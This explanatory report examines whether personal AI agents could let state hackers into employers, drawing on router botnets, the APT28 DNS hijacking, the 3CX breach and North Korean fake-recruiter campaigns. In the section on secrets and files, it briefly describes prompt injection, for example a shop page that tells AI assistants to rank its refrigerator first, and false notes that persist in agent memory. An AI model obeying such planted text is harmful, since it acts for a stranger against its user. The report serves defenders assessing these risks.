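# Personal AI agents as a way for state hackers into employers and infrastructure

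## Personal AI agents, state hackers and pivots

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is software that a private person runs or subscribes to and that acts for them through their accounts and devices. A chatbot can draft an email for the user to send. In the Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explains that an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. To do that, it needs access to the user's mailbox. People also give these agents access to their calendars, chats and files, and sometimes to the terminal, the window where a user types commands to the computer. Some of the accounts people connect to their agents belong to their employers.

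Foreign governments are interested in some employers. A state actor is a hacking group that works for a government or takes direction from one. Such groups already exploit equipment that their targets don't own, including home routers and employees' private computers. Security people call a compromised device or account a pivot when its trusted access lets an intruder into something else. A personal agent with access to a work mailbox could become a pivot.

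### A working day with OpenClaw

The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found from the dated record of changes to its code that it first appeared on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, though press accounts often give its original name as Clawdbot. It became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. According to the post announcing the final name, lawyers for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had asked for a change from the pun on Claude. An employer searching its computers or old security notices for the software may need any of these names.

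In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and promised that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation and stay open source. The foundation opened that summer as an American non-profit. OpenAI was among its large donors, and Steinberger still made the technical decisions.

OpenClaw runs wherever its owner installs it, such as a laptop, a spare machine at home or a rented server. It uses a language model from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of the program into five parts. A gateway connects it to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A runtime assembles the model's input and carries out its decisions, using a layer of tools for files, the browser and messages. Add-ons extend the tools, and stored sessions let new tasks build on earlier ones.

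A maintenance planner at a regional water company might have OpenClaw on a laptop at home. One morning the planner asks it, through WhatsApp, to summarise recent conversations and make a to-do list. It reads the planner's private inbox and work Slack, because the planner linked both. Two items on the list are meetings, so it proposes times and sends the invitations. Later that day it compares refrigerators on shopping sites for the planner and copies figures from documents into a spreadsheet for a supplier review. It also notes that the planner dislikes meetings before ten.

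The to-do list and the refrigerator are Jin and colleagues' examples of ordinary use. Nothing has gone wrong here, but one program, with one set of notes, has moved all day between a private life and a utility's internal conversations, and nobody at the utility decided that it should. That makes it an unsanctioned agent, meaning one that someone uses for work without the employer's approval or knowledge.

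### The commercial agents, and how many people use them

OpenClaw users have to install and maintain software. During 2026, the large companies removed that work, mostly by running the agent on their own computers.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse was modelled on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, described them as always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A user can talk to the same dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI had already launched another agent, ChatGPT Work, in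 July. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* that it can gather material across apps and files to produce documents and spreadsheets.

Google's personal AI agent is Gemini Spark. By late July, subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan could use it in the United States, and AI Ultra subscribers could use it in most of the world, though not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). In October, Google began merging it into the main Gemini app (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*).

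Private and workplace products already overlap. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and debugging computer systems among the intended uses of dots, which OpenAI sells to individuals on its Pro plan as well as to businesses. Here, a dot counts as a personal agent if it runs on an employee's own subscription, even if it does the same work in the same Slack channels as one the employer buys and manages, which does not count.

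Good figures on how many people use personal AI agents are scarce. The popular measure for OpenClaw has been stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Fortune (2026) counted more than 145,000 by early February, but a star is a bookmark, and many people who leave one never install the software. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenClaw the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with over 220,000 running copies. In July, OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation put growth at 4.5 million "new claws" a week without defining a claw. If each were a person, that would be some eighteen million new users a month. That is very hard to reconcile with a report two months later in Oman Observer, *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, which said such agents were popular with programmers but had yet to catch on widely. "New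 claws" seems more likely to mean downloads or new installations, many of them automated.

ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, puts Muse at more than 500,000 users and two million prompts in its first week, with over 250,000 people using it daily. That is about four prompts per user, so a good share of them were probably just trying it out. The largest number in circulation, the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), covers all of ChatGPT and doesn't show how many people have a dot.

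None of these counts separates use at home from use at work. Hundreds of thousands of people have certainly tried a personal agent, but the number that matters to an institution is how many have linked one to an employer's account.

### The secrets and files involved

An agent gets into accounts by holding credentials that stand in for its user. One kind is a session token, a stored secret showing that the user has already signed in. It lets someone who signed in to webmail on Monday open it on Tuesday without retyping the password. Anyone who copies the token can often use it the same way until it expires or the service cancels it.

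OAuth is a technical standard that lets a user permit one program to act in their account on another service. This permission is called a grant and is held as a token. People create one, for example, when they press "Allow" on a screen asking whether a scheduling app may see their calendar. Users tend to forget these grants, and changing the password does not necessarily end them.

A connector links an agent to an outside service such as email or chat, and it usually relies on a grant of this kind. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that someone linking an email account chooses whether the agent may only read mail or may also send it, and can disconnect the service later. An employer whose mail is in the account may never learn of the user's choice.

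A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent a new ability, such as filing expense receipts. In OpenClaw it is a folder of written instructions and sometimes small programs. Wang and colleagues note that these programs can run directly on the owner's computer without the language model inspecting them, so installing a skill is similar to installing software.

Agent memory is the set of files where an agent keeps notes and instructions between sessions. These would include the planner's dislike of early meetings, who the planner is and how the agent should behave. OpenClaw loads the files at the start of every session, so a false note can continue to affect the agent in later sessions.

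Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. A shop could put a line on its product page telling AI assistants to rank its refrigerator first, and an agent comparing refrigerators might do so. The model receives its owner's request and the shop's page as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part the agent should obey. When OpenClaw took its present name in January 2026, Steinberger still called prompt injection an "industry-wide unsolved problem".

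An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from a computer and sends them to an attacker. A typical victim downloads a pirated game, which may run properly while the malware copies the logins saved in the browser. An infostealer has to run on the victim's computer, whereas prompt injection can misuse an agent that already holds the secrets, without moving them or leaving any malware for an antivirus program to find.

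### What state actors want, and how anyone knows who they are

Governments break into institutions for a few recurring reasons. The oldest is espionage, or reading the mail and documents of ministries, arms makers, telephone companies and the firms that advise them. In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusions, in which hackers got into several federal departments through an update to widely used network software.

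A second aim is lasting access to infrastructure for use in a later crisis. US agencies warned in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a group they tied to the Chinese state, had maintained access to the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases for at least five years. Because those networks held little worth spying on, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt the organisations' services if a conflict came. A third aim, mainly North Korea's, is money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

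The same agent is more useful for some of these aims than for others. A spy who can read the planner's work conversations may already have what they wanted. A hacker targeting the pumps has only a foothold and must still get from the office network to the control systems. A thief will look for someone who approves payments.

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who was behind an intrusion. Investigators compare its malware, rented servers, victims, working hours and mistakes with those of earlier cases, and governments can add intercepted communications that they rarely publish. American intelligence agencies grade their confidence as low, moderate or high, and even high confidence is not certainty. Companies also express uncertainty through the names they choose. Microsoft gives groups it ties to China names ending in "Typhoon" and uses provisional names beginning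 with "Storm" for activity it cannot yet place. Saying that an intrusion is "linked to" a country is a weaker claim than saying it was "directed by" the government, particularly where contractors and criminals work sometimes for the state and sometimes for themselves.

### Relay, interception and pivot

News that state hackers have compromised thousands of home devices can refer to three quite different situations, all of which a home router can illustrate.

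The intruder may use the router only as a relay, to pass on traffic and hide where it came from. A large set of compromised routers and other devices used this way is called a covert network. The target, perhaps a power company on another continent, sees a connection from an ordinary household. That household usually has nothing to do with the target, and the intruder needs only its internet address.

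Interception targets the household itself or someone in it. The intruder uses the router to read or redirect its owner's traffic, hoping to capture logins or messages. Encryption protects much of that traffic, so interception tends to be more selective.

In a pivot, the intruder uses access the owner already has to enter another system. A private laptop with an open connection to the office provides such access, as does a personal email account that can reset a work password, while a router seldom provides much.

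The categories can overlap. An intercepted password may turn an account into a pivot, and one laptop can be all three at once. Keeping them separate still matters because the size of a covert network is often mistaken for the number of institutions entered through their employees' homes. Much of the published record on routers concerns relays. The remedies also differ. An employer can do little about strangers' routers beyond distrusting logins from home internet addresses, but it can decide what an employee's laptop or account can reach.

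A computer running a personal agent can become a relay like any other, and the agent adds nothing to that risk. It may add to the risk of a pivot, because it gathers access grants for many services in one place, stays on while its owner is asleep, and reads text from strangers that it may mistake for instructions. The added risk may still be small, since the planner's browser already held a live Slack session before OpenClaw was installed, and an infostealer would have taken it. It is unclear whether an agent holding work credentials changes the risk that other personal devices already pose.

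## Reading the campaigns that used home routers

State actors have hijacked thousands of home routers, and governments and security companies have described several of these campaigns in detail. Owners rarely notice because the Wi-Fi keeps working, and manufacturers stop issuing security updates for a model after some years. Routers are also cheap to attack. Danny Adamitis, a researcher at the American network company Lumen, described an earlier case in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Russia's Forest Blizzard Is Abusing Home + Small Office Routers for Cred Theft* (2026). As he recalled, a flaw in Microsoft's Outlook was then selling for $250,000 to $500,000, while a flaw in the routers in front of the mail servers cost about $5,000 and exposed the same mail.

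Investigators call these devices small office/home office (SOHO) routers. The term describes the type of product, not where it is installed, so a SOHO router may be in a flat, a dentist's surgery or a foreign ministry. Investigators seldom publish how many of the routers in a campaign were in homes.

In each campaign, an employer needs to know whether the routers served as relays, for interception or as pivots.

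### Volt Typhoon and the KV botnet

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies found inside energy, water and communications organisations, hid behind the KV botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, released in January 2024, the vast majority were Cisco and Netgear routers that their manufacturers no longer supported. The department reported hundreds of routers, counting only devices in the United States, while Lumen, which had made the network public the month before, reported thousands of routers and firewalls.

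MITRE's *KV Botnet Activity* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, records that Volt Typhoon used these routers as chains of relays between its operators and its victims. The victims included energy and telecommunications companies, and organisations in the US territory of Guam.

The group usually entered victims' networks through the victims' own internet-facing equipment, such as firewalls and VPN appliances, rather than through home routers, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners. A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection that lets staff reach an office network from outside. Once in, the group collected administrators' logins and came back through the VPN, looking like staff. In one confirmed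 case, it probably entered through an unpatched firewall and apparently found an administrator's account improperly stored there. Patching that firewall would probably have stopped the intrusion, but replacing old home routers would not have.

The dates also suggest that the routers were not the way in, because the KV botnet, as far as anyone has dated it, is younger than the oldest intrusions it helped to hide. MITRE dates the botnet's activity from October 2022, and Lumen from February 2022 at the latest, as Uren reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026). In February 2024, the US agencies said the hackers had had access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

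The agencies report that in some cases Volt Typhoon targeted the personal email accounts of key network and IT staff, but it did so after breaking into their employer. The agencies do not explain what it wanted from those accounts.

In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the machines that controlled the network. Restarting a router removed the block and left the router open to reinfection. The Justice Department urged owners to replace the old models, which remained vulnerable to Volt Typhoon and other hackers.

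### Raptor Train and its customers

A later covert network, Raptor Train, was far larger, with more than 200,000 consumer devices according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* (September 2024). The devices included routers, internet cameras, video recorders and network storage drives. Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, built and controlled the network, and offered customers an online application that let them log in and control particular devices.

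The FBI also holds the company responsible for the intrusions that Microsoft attributes to Flax Typhoon, a group that has targeted organisations in Taiwan and elsewhere, including government agencies and manufacturers. American investigators say its victims also include universities, telecommunications providers and media organisations.

The Justice Department says hackers used the hijacked devices to make their activity look like routine household traffic. Some of the devices could have had other uses, because a storage drive may hold a small firm's files and the customers' application included a menu of hostile commands. Still, the department reported no case in which anyone reached an employer through an employee's camera or router.

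To shut the network down, the FBI took over the hackers' control system and used it to send disabling commands to the malware. Someone tried to stop this by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic, but failed. Raptor Train had by then run for more than four years, according to Uren's dates.

### How a covert network hides its users

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and fifteen partner agencies in nine other countries described the general pattern in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* on 23 April 2026. The NCSC believes that most hacking groups linked to China, which previously obtained their own servers, now work through covert networks. It also cites evidence that Chinese information security companies build and maintain these networks.

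A hacker joins the network at an entry node, typically a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices, called traversal nodes, and comes out at an exit node, usually in the same region as the target. If a group used such a network against the planner's water company, the company's logs would show a household broadband connection in the area, much as they do when the planner works from home.

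Groups have used these networks at every stage of an intrusion, from first scanning a target to removing stolen data. They also use them for ordinary browsing, so that nobody can connect them with their reading about a victim or technique.

Many organisations block a list of hostile internet addresses, but against a covert network such a list soon goes out of date. One network may contain hundreds of thousands of devices, and its operators add new ones as owners patch or discard the old. A group may also have several networks to choose from, so blocking all of one would not necessarily keep the group out. The NCSC calls this "indicator of compromise extinction", a phrase it takes from the security firm Mandiant. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an address, that defenders use to recognise an intruder.

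Sharing also makes attribution harder, because several groups may use the same network and some networks carry legitimate customers' traffic. A login from a router in such a network shows which network carried the traffic, but not who sent it. A news report that an attack came from "an address used by Volt Typhoon" is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been when groups kept their own servers.

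The only preference the NCSC describes for an exit node is its location, and nothing in the advisory suggests that operators choose routers by where the owners work. With so many devices, some exit nodes near a large employer must belong to its staff by coincidence, but the agencies describe no operator taking advantage of this. Because of relay campaigns, a local household address is poor evidence that the person logging in is an employee. The NCSC advises organisations to ask whether they should expect connections from consumer broadband at all.

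### The Russian campaign against webmail logins

On 7 April 2026, Microsoft, Lumen and the American and British governments disclosed a campaign by APT28 that used routers mainly to intercept traffic. Microsoft calls the group Forest Blizzard, and others call it Fancy Bear. The NCSC judges that it is "almost certainly" Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The group also broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016 (Krebs on Security, 2026).

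The campaign exploited the Domain Name System, or DNS, which computers use to look up the numerical address of a website from its name. Laptops and phones usually use whichever lookup service the router specifies. APT28 used known flaws in older routers, mainly from TP-Link and MikroTik, to change that setting, so every device behind the router sent its lookups to servers that the group ran. The group installed no malware on the routers.

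Most of the answers from those servers were correct, so nobody in the house had reason to notice. For selected domain names, often those of mail and login services, the servers returned the address of a machine that the group controlled. The group used that machine to intercept traffic between the user and the real service and tried to read it. According to the FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026), the group collected passwords, authentication tokens, emails and browsing information.

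The tokens could open work accounts even where the employer used multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Lumen found that the group could collect a token after the user had completed that step. Adamitis compared a stolen token to a work badge, which admits whoever taps it. Repairing the router does not cancel a stolen token, and Microsoft warned that resetting the lookup settings would not stop an intruder who had already stolen credentials.

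However, the group's machine could not present a valid certificate for Microsoft's service. Browsers check this digital document to verify a site's identity, so the browser would have shown a warning. In the cases Microsoft describes, the group could read the traffic only if the user ignored that warning, and the FBI states the same condition.

Lumen's account is less consistent. Its introduction describes an attack that needed no interaction from the user, but in its technical explanation the user ignores the warning or clicks through it. That explanation includes the phrase "if warnings were present", which allows for cases without a warning, but Lumen describes none. A work laptop configured to refuse connections with a bad certificate would have stopped the interception that Microsoft saw.

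APT28 hijacked routers indiscriminately, then looked for useful victims with what the Justice Department describes as an automated filter. The domain names that a household looked up probably helped. Adamitis explained that these names can show which company's mail server someone there connects to. Lumen believes the group compared them with a list of organisations it already wanted to reach. Of the router campaigns, this one comes closest to a state actor finding an institution through an employee's home.

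### Counting the victims

Accounts of the campaign's size range from 200 organisations to 18,000 networks, because the figures measure different things.

| Figure | Who counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 290,000 | Lumen | Internet addresses that sent at least one lookup to the group's servers between 12 December 2025 and 13 January 2026 |
| About 40,000 | Lumen | Addresses with at least five contacts over a month, which Lumen calls low-confidence victims |
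| 18,000 | Lumen | Addresses with at least ten contacts in thirty days, which Lumen calls moderate-confidence victims |
| 5,000 | Microsoft | Consumer devices affected by the group's lookup servers |
| Over 200 | Microsoft | Organisations affected by the same servers |
| At least 3 | Microsoft | African government bodies whose own servers were targets of interception |

Krebs on Security wrote that the hackers took tokens from users on more than 18,000 networks, which is a stronger claim than Lumen's data supports. An address with ten contacts probably belonged to someone whose lookups the group could watch. Reading that person's mail took a further step, and Microsoft saw false answers in only a limited number of cases. The number of addresses also doesn't exactly match the number of households or networks, because internet providers reassign addresses and sometimes share one among several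 customers. Neither Lumen nor Microsoft published a count of the accounts the group entered.

The reports also give different start dates. The FBI and the Justice Department trace the group's theft of router credentials to at least 2024. The British NCSC's *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026) describes the group setting up hostile lookup servers from 2024 onward. Lumen dates the earliest activity it saw to May 2025, when a router associated with the Afghan government began sending lookups to one of the group's machines. Microsoft describes large-scale exploitation since at least August 2025.

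Lumen links the mass hijacking of routers in August to the exposure of Authentic Antics, a tool that APT28 used to steal Microsoft logins. The NCSC published an analysis of the tool on 5 August, and the hijacking began the next day. APT28 had already tried the router method on a small scale, so it had a replacement ready.

The known victims were largely governments and companies that handle other people's data. Microsoft saw the group intercept some traffic to Outlook on the web and, separately, traffic to government servers in Africa that Microsoft does not host. Lumen looked for connections from the group's machines to mail services and took each one as a sign of at least one hijacked account. It matched some of these connections to foreign ministries and police forces in North Africa, Central America and South-East Asia, and another to a national identity platform in a European country.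 Most of the victims it found were connected with IT, hosting and small cloud providers in Europe, and Lumen could not tell where the people using those services were. The NCSC says the group also worked by hand on a small number of MikroTik routers, often in Ukraine, that were probably valuable for intelligence.

The campaign is good evidence that a hijacked router can expose a work account, and that a state actor has used routers to collect institutional mail. It is much weaker evidence that attackers reach employers through employees' home routers. Some of the routers evidently belonged to institutions, as the Afghan one did. Microsoft did not report how many of the 200 organisations it identified were affected through someone working at home, or where the routers were in the African cases.

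Microsoft also did not report the group moving from a mailbox into the rest of an organisation's network. It saw the group only collect information, but warned that the group could use this access to pivot into company networks or act there as a valid user.

A personal agent's exposure to such a campaign depends partly on where it runs. Muse and dots run in data centres, so their traffic to a user's mailbox does not pass through the home router, although the user's logins still do. OpenClaw on a laptop at home would use the same lookup servers as the browser. But a program that checks certificates in the normal way rejects a false one, so a properly built agent may be safer here than its owner, who can click past a browser's warning.

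Adamitis worried more about identity. An agent that gathers information from several files needs some identity to open them, and he was unsure how anyone would monitor it. His interviewer, Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft, pointed out that accounts that machines use to connect to other machines do not go through two-factor login.

### Operation Masquerade

The FBI announced its response, Operation Masquerade, on the day of the disclosure. Again with a court's permission, it sent commands to hijacked TP-Link routers in more than 23 US states. The commands collected evidence, pointed the routers back to their internet providers' lookup services and closed the group's way in. The Justice Department said the FBI had collected none of the owners' content and had tested the commands on the affected models beforehand. Lumen, working with Microsoft and the authorities, also took the group's own servers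 offline.

The repair covered only the American part of a worldwide campaign, and the department mentions only TP-Link routers, although Lumen had also seen many from MikroTik. The repair should last longer than the KV one, which a restart undid, but an owner can still reverse it with a factory reset, and a router too old for updates may then be vulnerable again. Only the users, their employers or the services concerned could cancel the passwords and tokens that the group already held. Lumen expects APT28 to resume by other means, as it did in August 2025.

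### Campaigns reported since May 2026

The KV botnet had four parts when Lumen first described it. One, also called KV, carried traffic, and another, JDY, scanned the internet for weak points. The takedown and the publicity largely ended KV's activity. Lumen has since reported that JDY grew from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500, and from two Cisco models to equipment from at least seven manufacturers. Most of the devices are in the United States, and most of the addresses they scanned belonged to the US military and associated bodies.

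JDY's malware scans for vulnerable systems but does not break into them. When a flaw in Fortinet's security equipment became public, JDY's scans for that equipment rose immediately. Anyone's home router can therefore help a state actor find an employer's firewall before the employer patches it.

On 26 August 2026 the American authorities acted against another Chinese supplier. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber National Mission Force, attributes the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, which has had business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security. The company's products include QScan, which searches for vulnerable systems and can exploit them, and QTRouter, which hides where traffic comes from.

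Lumen describes QTRouter as a preconfigured device that gives the company's operators and customers access to a relay network, not as a hijacked router. The FBI says the relays include compromised smart devices, commercial proxy services and addresses in Alibaba's cloud. Lumen emphasises the commercial services. The company bought subscriptions to a Chinese service that people use to get round state censorship, and its customers' traffic mixed with that of ordinary subscribers. If renting relays keeps proving easier than hijacking them, the number of infected routers will become a poorer guide to the amount of hidden traffic.

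The news coverage of QTFY also shows why an employer should check the outcome of each attempt. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* opened by reporting that hackers had used the tools to breach multiple federal agencies, and named the Senate among the targets. According to the agencies' timeline, the scan of the Senate in March 2026 led to an unsuccessful attempt to get in. Attempts on the Department of Energy in 2018 and on election systems in 2019 and 2026 also failed. The agencies report that the group used previously unknown flaws against three Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024, but they don't report what it gained.

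Other entries are unambiguous, such as the one for May 2024, when the group scanned power and telecommunications companies, exploited a flaw in one make of network gateway, and took data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. When the agencies name the weakness, it is usually in the kind of software or equipment that institutions run themselves.

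Seizing QTFY's internet domains disabled both products, according to the FBI, because the company had built the domain names into them. Uren counts this as the third Chinese botnet the United States has disrupted since December 2023, and expects the operators to rebuild.

In July 2026, *Russian hackers exploiting vulnerable internet routers, NSA warns* (Betz, 2026) reported a warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA that Russian government-backed hackers were using vulnerable routers to reach business and critical infrastructure networks. CircleID's *FBI Warns of Russian Cyber Campaign Targeting Vulnerable Routers* identifies the hackers as Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, which is separate from the GRU, so this does not appear to be a continuation of the April campaign. *US and security allies warn Russian attacks on critical infrastructure are ramping up* (Fadilpašić, 2026)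 reported that the routers were misconfigured ones inside critical infrastructure firms. A utility that read only the headlines might have told its staff to update their home routers, although the warning was about the routers in its own buildings.

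## Reading the cases that began on an employee's own computer

A personal computer that someone also uses for work may hold the employer's passwords and VPN settings, unlike a home router. In the best-documented case of this kind, North Korean hackers went from an employee's personal computer into the network of 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, and then tampered with that software.

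### 3CX and a retired trading program

3CX makes software for calls, video meetings and chat. The company says it has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

In 2022, a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for trading futures, on a personal computer. Its maker, Trading Technologies, had retired the program in April 2020 but left it on its website. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* dates the hackers' break-in at Trading Technologies to 2021. From November 2021, visitors who downloaded X_TRADER got a copy containing malware.

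The usual advice would not have helped the employee, because the program came from the maker's own website and carried the maker's valid digital signature, which should prove that nobody else has altered a file. The only warning was the program's age. Google's security analysts reported in February 2022 that hackers had compromised the website, but they apparently missed the tampered program, which stayed there until August.

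The malware gave the hackers administrator-level control of the computer. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, Mandiant, which the company had hired to investigate, judged that the hackers stole the employee's work login from that machine. The earliest trace of them inside 3CX is from two days after the infection, when they used that login to connect through the company VPN. According to Zero Day, the login also had administrator rights at 3CX.

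Once inside, the hackers collected more passwords and moved from machine to machine until they reached the build systems, which 3CX uses to turn its source code into programs for Windows and Mac. They added malicious code to the product, and customers downloaded it from 3CX as a normal version. On 29 March 2023 several security companies warned that the software was compromised, and 3CX confirmed it the next day.

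The hackers seem to have been interested in very few customers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that they sent further malware to only a small subset, including cryptocurrency firms. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) also lists the defence sector among the targets. Zero Day reported no evidence that the hackers had stolen any cryptocurrency before the security companies exposed them.

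The employee was probably not the intended target either. Trading Technologies counted 97 people who downloaded the tampered program, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the hackers expected someone from a telephone software company to be among them. More likely, they checked what each infected machine gave them access to. Symantec found the same program at four of its customers, including one energy organisation in the United States and one in Europe. Energy companies also trade futures, which may be why the program was there. It is unclear what the hackers did at those organisations, if anything.

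### How firm the 3CX account is

The X_TRADER infection more likely began on the employee's personal computer than inside 3CX's network. Krebs on Security reports that Mandiant found the infection on the personal computer. One line in the MITRE ATT&CK entry has X_TRADER running inside 3CX's own network, which would make this an ordinary case of malware on a work computer. But according to the same entry, the hackers got in with legitimate VPN credentials, which they would hardly have needed if their malware was already running inside.

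The date of the installation is less certain. SiliconANGLE (2023) puts it in April 2022, which would have given the hackers nearly a year inside 3CX. MITRE ATT&CK dates the first activity to November 2022, which still leaves them months. The two-day gap runs only to the first login that Mandiant found, and an earlier login may have left no trace.

Mandiant labels the hackers UNC4736 and has high confidence that they are connected to North Korea. Digital Watch's *Mandiant*, a summary of the firm's findings, reports only moderate confidence that they are tied to AppleJeus, a group that steals for money. Kaspersky and the Slovak security company ESET named Lazarus, a label that researchers apply loosely to several North Korean groups. The disagreement matters little to an employer, because all the groups named work for the same state.

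In its account of the intrusion, 3CX did not report whether its VPN required a second proof of identity. A VPN that admitted only company-managed computers would probably have blocked the login, even with the right password. But that rule also stops staff from working on their own machines. A less disruptive measure would have been to keep administrator logins off private computers, so that the hackers arrived with only an ordinary employee's rights.

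The hackers did not need an AI agent for any of this, although infostealers have since copied agents' files from infected computers. As with the water planner's Slack session, an agent on the 3CX employee's computer would have mattered only if it had access that the other programs there lacked.

### Recruiters who were hackers

The 3CX hackers waited for people to download a program, but in another North Korean operation, hackers contact software developers directly. They pose as recruiters, offer well-paid work and ask each candidate to complete a coding test at home, as many real employers do. The test project contains malware that copies saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and can give the hackers control of the computer.

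Researchers first described the campaign in November 2023 and called it Contagious Interview. MITRE ATT&CK's *Contagious Interview* (2025) lists six other names for the group, including PurpleBravo and DeceptiveDevelopment. Governments have since added WaterPlum, so someone reading the news could easily mistake one operation for several.

On 18 September 2026, agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany jointly attributed the campaign to North Korea. They placed the group under the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which answers to the ruling party's Central Committee (Starks, 2026, *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*). The agencies listed in *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) include Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services, so the judgement may rest on more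 than malware evidence.

The agencies counted at least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries. Greig (2026), in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*, gives the period as December 2025 to July 2026 and the number of affected cryptocurrency wallets as about 7,000. The hackers took at least $10.71 million, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). Contagious Interview depends on infecting many devices, since that total averages about $360 per device. A different North Korea-linked operation took over $400 million through fake video calls, by the FBI's count in The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026).

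Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel could study one part of it unusually closely because the hackers had misconfigured a server, exposing the database in which they tracked their teams' results. Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, counted 2,726 infected computers belonging to developers and 26,584 wallets, worth up to $12 million, in data covering January to March 2026. Expel has high confidence that the group works for the North Korean state. The $12 million is the value of the wallets the hackers had recorded, and they probably couldn't take much of it, because many owners protected their wallets with a hardware token, a physical device that must approve each payment. Hutchins confirmed that money from at least 13 wallets had reached an address North Korea controls.

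These counts cannot be added together, because Expel's group is probably a subset of the governments' 30,000 devices and the periods overlap. They also do not show a trend. SentinelLABS's *Contagious Interview* found over 230 victims between January and March 2025 and warned that the real number was probably much higher, so Expel's larger figure a year later may reflect a better view of the hackers' records more than growth in the campaign.

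In June 2026, *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a second group of North Korean hackers had adopted the method and begun to lure developers with fake jobs.

### From the developer to the employer

There is much less published evidence of entry into employers than thirty thousand infected devices would suggest. Many of the devices belonged to professional software developers, so they ought to have produced a good number of cases like 3CX.

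Hutchins saw the group take wallets and passwords from individual machines, but saw no attempt to move around inside company networks. Greig gives a more worrying account, in which hackers kept their access in the hope that a technology company would hire the victim. He adds that at least one blockchain company had confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. Both may be right. Expel watched one group of about thirty operators for a few months, and a hacker waiting for a victim to find work has no employer's network to enter yet. Some victims presumably had no employer at the time, which would also have reduced the number of intrusions.

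One incident resembles 3CX on a small scale. On 18 March 2026 it emerged that hackers had put malware into fast-draft, an extension for programmers' code editors. Expel had already traced the server behind that malware to the group it was watching. Expel's records showed that someone with the same full name as the extension's developer had been infected on 9 March. Hutchins thinks the hackers may have searched their stolen passwords for anything that would let them spread malware, though they could have targeted the developer deliberately. Requiring a physical security key to publish a new version would probably have made a stolen password useless.

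Candidates can also expose their employer by taking the coding test on a work laptop. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) identified 3,136 internet addresses linked to likely targets between August 2024 and September 2025. It also used network traffic to identify twenty organisations that were potential victims, in industries from finance to IT services and in countries from Belgium to Vietnam. In several cases, Recorded Future concluded that a candidate had probably run the malicious code on a company device.

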